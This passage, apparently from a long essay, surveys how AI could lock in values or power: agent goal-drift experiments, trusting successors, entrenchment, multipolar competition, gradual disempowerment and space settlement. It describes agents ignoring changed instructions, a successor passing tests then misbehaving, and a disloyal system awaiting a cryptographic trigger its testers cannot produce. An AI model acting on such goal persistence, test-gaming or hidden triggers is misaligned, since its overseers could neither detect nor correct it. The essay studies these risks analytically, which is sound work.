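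This result matters for the proposal to reset AI systems, because a restored copy has to find out what has happened since its creation. If it learns this from the records of a system that has drifted, it may adopt the drift along with the facts. But the effect depended on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

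Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions halfway through some runs, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent can therefore stick to a goal because it is repeating its earlier behaviour, and someone who watched only the first half of the run might mistake that repetition for loyalty.

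Neither experiment provides much evidence about long periods. The longest runs in the first were only a little over 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). In both, the agents got their goals from written instructions, while a lasting institution would presumably build goals into its systems through training. The agents also usually had to choose between two clear options, under pressure designed to make them drift.

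The number of runs is another limit. Even if each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 clean runs counted as a full year of real service, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its annual risk of drifting was below about 1.25 per cent. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean runs. An institution with enough AI systems could run that many tests, but they would cover only situations the testers could think of and simulate.

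### Trusting a modified successor

An institution that wants better AI can't rely on resets alone, because it must eventually replace the tested system with a new one. In theory, even an AI that can prove theorems about its successor has a problem.

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same mathematical system, the AI has to prove that everything its own system proves is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, prevents this. If a sufficiently strong system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can already prove that statement. A system that could do this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

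Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper. The AI can still prove that a successor with a weaker mathematical system is reliable, but each successor then needs a weaker system than the last, and in the simplest version the chain eventually ends. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that lets a reasoner trust its future judgements in a limited sense without proving them correct.

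The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but an institution can still test successors and accept strong evidence, as people do when they trust a mathematician. Small errors can then add up. Suppose a successor passes if it disagrees with its predecessor in at most 1 per cent of test cases. After 50 replacements, the latest system could disagree with the original in half of them. Comparing every successor with the original keeps the difference within 1 per cent, as long as the original can still understand the cases.

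A more capable successor might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and using many testers at once. Even then, a disloyal system could wait for a signal that its testers can't produce. For example, multiplying two enormous primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible, so the system could wait until someone showed it the two primes behind a particular number. Its testers would have to find that plan by inspecting the system itself, which requires much better methods than researchers have today.

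### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of loyal AI systems, and wants to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that nobody on Earth could then overthrow it. A strike or mutiny would have no effect, because AI could do all the essential work. The institution would also have the resources to watch everyone.

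In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could probably do at least as many calculations a second as a human brain. At that price, having a human-level AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the average person produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade, and a thousandfold fall would bring the cost down to $88 a year. Automation could also make the world much richer.

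The institution might need less surveillance than this, because it would only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. Forethought names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might disable a centralised one everywhere. Such an attack would be a common cause of failure, like the shared failure in the calculation with 11 copies.

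Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution when they first meet. They cite models that put the first sighting of another civilisation billions of years away, so aliens may not matter for the next few million years. Usable energy will also run out eventually, and some unknown physical event might disrupt the whole universe. An order that stays on Earth would have less time, because the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life within one or two billion years.

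### How rulers could entrench themselves

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes further ways to make values last. Human death has limited even the most entrenched regimes, but digital minds could live indefinitely and copy themselves. He imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. This would address the weakness shown by Sandberg's figure, because an immortal ruler would no longer depend on generals with their own ambitions.

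Rulers could also design the next generation. MacAskill thinks that after AGI, the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would be much more likely to support it sincerely, because somebody had designed them to, than to hate it secretly and need constant surveillance, as people often imagine. The same ability could freeze moral opinion in a free society if parents and companies chose to create only minds that shared the views of their time.

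People might modify themselves, too. A believer could remove their own ability to doubt their religion, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent. If they also made themselves want to keep the change, they would probably never undo it. Such choices could shape the distant future if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

A dominant order could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each period of secure rule to prepare a longer one, so the decisive event could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A group might secure its own position first and fix particular laws later. As a hopeful example, he suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something similar. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and could last much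 longer if the country won the race to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions around them.

The American constitution also shows the limits of this idea, because it allowed for amendments and now differs in important ways from the original. Leaders who extend their power one period at a time can also change their minds in each period, so their power could outlast the goals they started with. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of a particular regime, so this kind of entrenchment would matter to him only if the early choices still affected the outcome.

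Rulers would also have an immediate reason to seek stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up political and technological change. If events moved 100 times as fast, a person with 50 years left to live would live through 5,000 years' worth of change. Someone who only wanted to die peacefully in office might therefore invest in measures that would far outlast them. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through developments other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

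### Doubts about a permanent order

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He calls his earlier account of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to weaken most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling a large society. But he notes that most governments today want to improve their societies, not preserve them exactly as they are, though this might change once little is left to improve.

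Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that rejects it can still choose it later, while a society that chooses it may never be able to go back. Suppose an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming locked in. If a locked-in society has only a 1 in a million chance each year of becoming open again, then in the long run the world is locked in 99.9 per cent of the time. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, it is locked in half of the time. The argument therefore works only if lock-in is much harder to leave than to enter, which is the claim in dispute.

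Reflection could also make an order's later goals depend less on its original ones. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that keep thinking seriously about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, wherever they started. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. The resulting order might still last for ages, but its founders' values would have made little difference. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue certain questions would keep their original values.

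Hanson doubts that anyone could remove competition. Karnofsky considers it the source of change that technology is least likely to end. As Karnofsky summarizes the criticism, rival societies would keep growing until nearly everyone had to work almost all the time just to survive. Such a future would be fairly predictable, but competition would shape it more than any ruler's plan would.

The same pressure could appear inside a single order once it spread through space. Suppose one colony in 10,000 drifts from the original goals, and the drifted colonies produce 10 per cent more new colonies in each wave of settlement. The drifted colonies would outnumber the loyal ones after about 97 waves. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that loyal colonies could expand just as quickly, because AI systems with different final goals can be equally good at gathering resources. That holds only if staying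 loyal barely slows a colony's expansion. Testing, supervision and limits on inquiry all take resources or slow learning, and a colony that abandoned them could use what it gained to expand.

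## Whether a world of several powers could last

A takeoff might also leave several states, companies or AI systems with comparable power, none able to overrule the others. *The polarity problem draft*, an online essay, describes a natural first idea of when this would happen, but considers it too vague to give probabilities. On this view, there will be several powers unless the first power-seeking AI system gains strength quickly enough, compared with the delay before the second appears, to stop the second from catching up.

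### A six-month lead

If two rivals follow the same growth path six months apart, and capability doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(6/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's share of their combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09× | 48% |
| 1 year | 1.4× | 41% |
| 3 months | 4× | 20% |
| 1 month | 64× | 1.5% |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000× | 0.01% |

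A power six months behind the leader is practically its equal when the doubling time is four years, but hardly matters when the doubling time is two weeks.

The advantage stays constant if the doubling time is constant, but it widens if growth accelerates, as it did for the two laboratories in the feedback model. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to national economies. The leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone, though Forethought thinks this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it.

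The leader would also need a lot of room to grow. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The leader needs more than 28 doublings before it produces 99 per cent of the two rivals' combined output. If output grows in step with energy use, the sunlight that reaches the Earth is enough for only about 13, and by then the leader is about 3.3 times as large as the follower. At this rate of acceleration, the leader would have to expand into space or take resources from others before it could win by growth alone, though with faster acceleration it could win on Earth.

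The follower can also copy the leader, but a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that this would help less than people expect, because leaks and spying run at an ordinary human pace. If the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal speed, plans that take six months to steal and understand are behind by 50 years of normal progress. However, a thief who copied the leader's AI model might need only hours and would get most of the accumulated software progress at once, though chips and factories are much harder to steal.

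In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that even gradual progress could let one project overpower all the others. He is answering people who, like Hanson, expect progress to be spread across many projects, and who add that coalitions would form against whoever was ahead. As the table shows, five equal followers can together outweigh a leader with a fourfold advantage, but it would take 65 to outweigh one with a 64-fold advantage. Coalitions are also hard to form. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could often overpower the strongest if they united, but they rarely unite.

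A leader may also decline to use its advantage. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a forum post, calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench their influence. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not bomb the Soviet Union. It adds that a monopoly on superintelligence might be easier to keep, because AI would provide far better surveillance than existed in the 1940s.

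### Whether competition would erode values

Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that even if no one wins, competition could determine what the world becomes. He imagined a population of digital minds that copy and modify themselves. Some have hobbies, friendships and conscious experiences that they value for their own sake, while others drop whatever does not help them work and multiply. If the second kind grow faster, they eventually own nearly everything, even if nobody wanted that result. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent this.

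The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander generalised the point in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every owner has the same reason to do this, so without an enforced agreement they all end up earning nothing again.

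Hanson applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). At the edge of an expanding civilisation, the next stars go to whoever arrives first. Colonists who use up everything they find to launch the next ships will outrun those who stop to build something worth having.

How much this selection matters depends on how much growth people give up for their values and how long growth lasts. Suppose a ruthless group starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year. The other 99 per cent belongs to people who devote a tenth of their output to things they care about, so their resources grow nine tenths as fast. After about 48 years, the two groups together use as much power as the Sun gives off, but the ruthless group's share has risen only to a little over a fifth. If the others instead devote half of their output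 to things they care about, the ruthless group overtakes them in just over 13 years. This selection is powerful, but growth on this scale can't continue for long within one solar system.

A civilisation might lose less than a tenth by acting on its values. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy beings can spread almost as fast as one that wants only to spread. It can settle first and create the happy beings later, when no territory is left to compete for. In 2019, Christiano discussed a more general version, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a group with other values and similar resources could copy any strategy a ruthless AI could use to gain influence, and so keep its share.

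This reply works best for patient agents whose values concern the distant future. People alive today want food, homes and free time now, and they need land and a breathable atmosphere that a machine economy could use for something else. Some values also rule out the winning strategy. A society that refuses to threaten civilians or replace its human officials can't copy a rival that does both. Shulman's and Christiano's arguments therefore make it less likely that competition would eliminate all values except growth, but they are less reassuring about values that restrict how people compete.

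### Treaties that AI could enforce

The fish farmers' problem disappears if somebody can force every owner to keep the filter running. There is usually nobody to do this between states, and rapid growth makes the problem worse. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose country A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war with country B today, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If they fight, A can expect 48 per cent of the original total and B 32 per cent. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave A, say, 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. But suppose A's AI is improving so fast that in a year its chance of winning will be 95 per cent. A could then expect 76 per cent from a war, so it would have no reason to leave B more than 24 per cent. Since B can expect 32 per cent by fighting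 now, it has a reason to attack today, unless A can commit itself now to keeping the earlier division.

AI might make such a commitment possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree on a treaty and align an AI system to enforce it. Both countries would also have to design all their military and law-enforcement AIs to obey the treaty, and each would need a way to verify that the other had done so. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

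Verifying the treaty is the hard part, because inspectors can check only the systems they are shown, however well they understand them, and a single hidden data centre might be enough to break the treaty. The faster growth is, the less time inspectors have to find it. A secret project that doubled its capability every month would be 64 times as capable after six months undetected. The countries also need to reach the agreement while B can still do serious damage, because A has little reason to sign once it is far ahead.

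If such a treaty worked, it might effectively end the world of several powers. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks evolutionary competition is unstable and that a singleton is likely in the long run, either because one faction wins or because the factions form a stable agreement. Such an agreement would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton if it could suppress any challenge to itself. The signatories could still govern themselves differently, as the states of a federation do, but the treaty would face all the difficulties of keeping a single order in place for a very long time.

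### Whether people would keep any influence

A stable balance between powers might do little for ordinary people if those powers no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that seeks power.

In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms have to attract people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies need living followers. AI could take over each of these roles, and a firm or government that insisted on using people would fall behind its rivals.

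Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to the public. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, with the further advantage of police and soldiers who never disobey.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and hardly influence decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

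Kulveit and colleagues argue that politics may fail to correct the economy, and culture may fail to correct politics, because influence can flow in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend entirely on a state that doesn't depend on them.

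*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion about humanity as a whole. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people, or at least to those with investments. The critic also questions how the handful of people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would lose control. If their AI systems were aligned, the systems would truthfully warn them in time, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal. The critic guesses that disempowerment of everyone, despite aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

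Owning capital is less secure than this argument suggests. Shareholders benefit from new AI businesses only if those businesses sell shares to the public, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could tax or seize what they own. The argument is still fairly strong for the few dozen people at the top keeping their influence, but much weaker for everyone else. The two sides largely agree that most people could lose their influence, and disagree mainly about whether those few dozen would lose it too.

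The critic also describes a scenario in which about 20 companies compete to sell AI systems, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them. People gradually accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects, and adopt beliefs that justify it. Careful investors keep their wealth for a while, but they are a shrinking minority. The notes describe this as a coherent possibility that nobody has shown to be likely.

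Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite in this way. It argues that AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to collude against people, and that "checks and balances forever" is far more likely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states replace people under pressure from competition, not through collusion, and better checks between them wouldn't remove that pressure. The observation about individuals is more useful, though the police, courts and voters who protect the weak today are also people.

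People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour of bankruptcy makes them empty a healthy bank. The prospect of very powerful AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before the AI exists. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but the outcome could still be bad, because the opposition might fail or start a war, and strikes and protests lose their force as machines replace workers and police.

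Some early signs of disempowerment would be measurable. The labour share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, so a steep, lasting fall would support the first step of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If both rose while governments remained as responsive to voters as before, the analogy with oil states would look weak.

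### Balance or conquest

Whether several powers can coexist depends on how much strength attack requires compared with defence. Suppose taking something requires k times the strength needed to hold it. A power can conquer a neighbour only if it is more than k times as strong. With k = 3, roughly the old rule of thumb for attacking a prepared position, a six-month lead is harmless if capability doubles every year but decisive if it doubles every three months. With k = 100, the same lead is harmless even if capability doubles every month.

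The real value of k depends on what the defender has to protect. If a country has ten vital sites and would collapse after losing any one of them, it must divide its defences while the attacker concentrates on a single target, and the defender's tenfold advantage at each site disappears. Spreading industry over many replaceable sites restores the advantage. Shared software can remove it again, because one flaw may give the attacker access to every site that runs the same program.

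Peace can also rest on the fear of retaliation, as it did in the Cold War. It does not then require defence to have the advantage over attack, but it lasts only while each side's weapons could survive a surprise attack. Every year also carries some risk of an accident.

MacAskill argues that strong defence-dominance could preserve a balance of power indefinitely, and with it the initial division of resources. He admits that there is little direct historical support for this. Castles favoured the defender until cannon arrived, and trenches did until tanks arrived. For the balance to last, k would have to stay above the greatest imbalance between any power and its possible attackers, either through every new invention or at least once technology reached maturity. In the second case, the powers would have to survive until then, and the final technology might favour the attacker.

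Space could upset the balance much sooner. In a November 2026 podcast with Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The United States might use this lead to keep rivals out of space or to build interceptors that undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the capability but not use it.

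### Settling other stars

Distance would change the contest between powers because communication would be slow. A message to the nearest star takes a little over four years, and getting a reply takes about eight and a half. If the economy at home doubled every year, it would be about 360 times as large by the time the reply arrived. A message across the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years.

Settlement could nevertheless begin early. Forethought's essay estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

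Some people conclude that coordination becomes permanently impossible once separate groups have sent out settlers. Émile Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that no authority could keep the peace over such distances, so settlement would probably lead to endless conflict. The claim about enforcement is convincing. Suppose a first wave of settlers leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and a police force follows 20 years later at 99.9 per cent. The police would catch up only after about 2,200 light years, by which time the settlers could have occupied every star along the way.

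But an authority doesn't have to chase settlers if it can decide what they carry. Rivals could agree on rules before launch and put the same treaty-enforcing AI in every craft. That would fail if even one group left without it, or if some copies drifted from their original goals. Groups that launched without an agreement could still exchange messages and make bargains later, though very slowly. Separation is permanent only on the largest scale, where the expansion of the universe is carrying distant groups of galaxies so far apart that their inhabitants will eventually be unable to signal or fight each other.

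This makes the period before launch unusually important. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property and limit weapons in space, because delaying expansion may require more international agreement than anyone can get. Baumann, in *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected*, also considers the work urgent. The method of allocation could matter for a very long time. A first-come rule would give most stars to whoever has the best rockets at the time, while a government auction would give most to whoever is richest.

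All of this assumes that the owners could defend what they received. MacAskill considers it plausible, but not established, that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, and there are physical arguments on both sides.

A one-tonne object at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 billion tonnes of TNT, or almost 9,000 Castle Bravo bombs. Light from the launch would arrive only slightly before the object, giving defenders about 16 days' warning if it came from the nearest star. The orbits of planets are easy to predict, so anything that must stay on one would be hard to protect.

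Taking over the system is much harder than damaging it. An invader has to slow down, which makes it visible and vulnerable, and then build an army from a small cargo while the defender can use the energy of a star. Defenders could also spread their industry over millions of moving habitats and put dust in the path of incoming objects, since hitting even a grain at their speed is destructive. A power that wanted more stars might therefore find conquest pointless, and the original division of property might last, but a power that feared or hated its neighbour could still do terrible damage.

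The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes large-scale human expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020), partly because he expects it to create new military dangers. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* defends expansion and argues that some uses of space make peace more likely. Satellites improve communication, and pictures of the Earth from a distance may encourage a sense of shared identity. However, those benefits come from activity near Earth, so they are weak evidence about relations between settlements light years apart.

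### The evidence of the silent sky

If other civilisations had gone through a similar transition and lasted, some might have spread far enough for astronomers to notice. Nobody has seen any, and one possible explanation is that such civilisations don't last.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, base a version of this on the growth of cities. When a city's population doubles, its output and energy use more than double. Such growth would reach infinity in a finite time, so it ends in a crisis unless an innovation resets it, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected into one planetary city eventually meets crises faster than it can innovate, and burns out. It can escape if it recognises the danger and chooses stability and well-being over growth. It then has no wish to spread through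 space and is hard to detect.

This hypothesis about planets is drawn from data about cities, and it has to hold for almost every civilisation. If 1,000 civilisations arose within view and each had a 1 per cent chance of continuing to expand, the chance of seeing no expanding civilisation would be about 1 in 23,000. The hypothesis also does not test whether civilisations last, because one that collapses and one that lives quietly for a billion years look the same from Earth.

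Robin Hanson and three colleagues (2021) argue that civilisations could last and expand without our having seen any. In their model, such civilisations prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, so observers like us can exist only where none has arrived yet. Expansion at nearly the speed of light would also leave little time to see them coming. At 99 per cent of that speed, a civilisation that starts 100 million light years away becomes visible only about a million years before it arrives. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations may already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. The model depends on a few assumptions about how life evolves, and on treating our position as typical.

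There may also be no other civilisations to see. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several best guesses and ignore how uncertain each one is. Suppose there is an even chance that one star in a billion produces a civilisation, and an even chance that only one in 10^20 does. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 50, but there is about a 50 per cent chance that there are none. Using realistic ranges for the origin of life and later steps, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

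This uncertainty makes the silence weak evidence about whether civilisations last. Suppose someone starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that civilisations usually last and spread visibly, or that they never do. If this person were certain that millions of civilisations had arisen within view, the silence would practically rule out the first hypothesis. If they instead think there is a 50 per cent chance that no other civilisation ever arose within view, the silence raises the probability of the second hypothesis only from 50 to about 67 per cent. If they put that chance at 90 per cent, the probability of the second hypothesis rises only to about 53 per cent.

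Finding life on Mars could strengthen the evidence. If that life had started independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be a rare accident. Some later step would then have to explain more of the lack of signs of other civilisations, and one candidate is the survival of technological civilisations. For this reason, Bostrom hoped in *Where Are They?* (2008) that probes would find no life on Mars.
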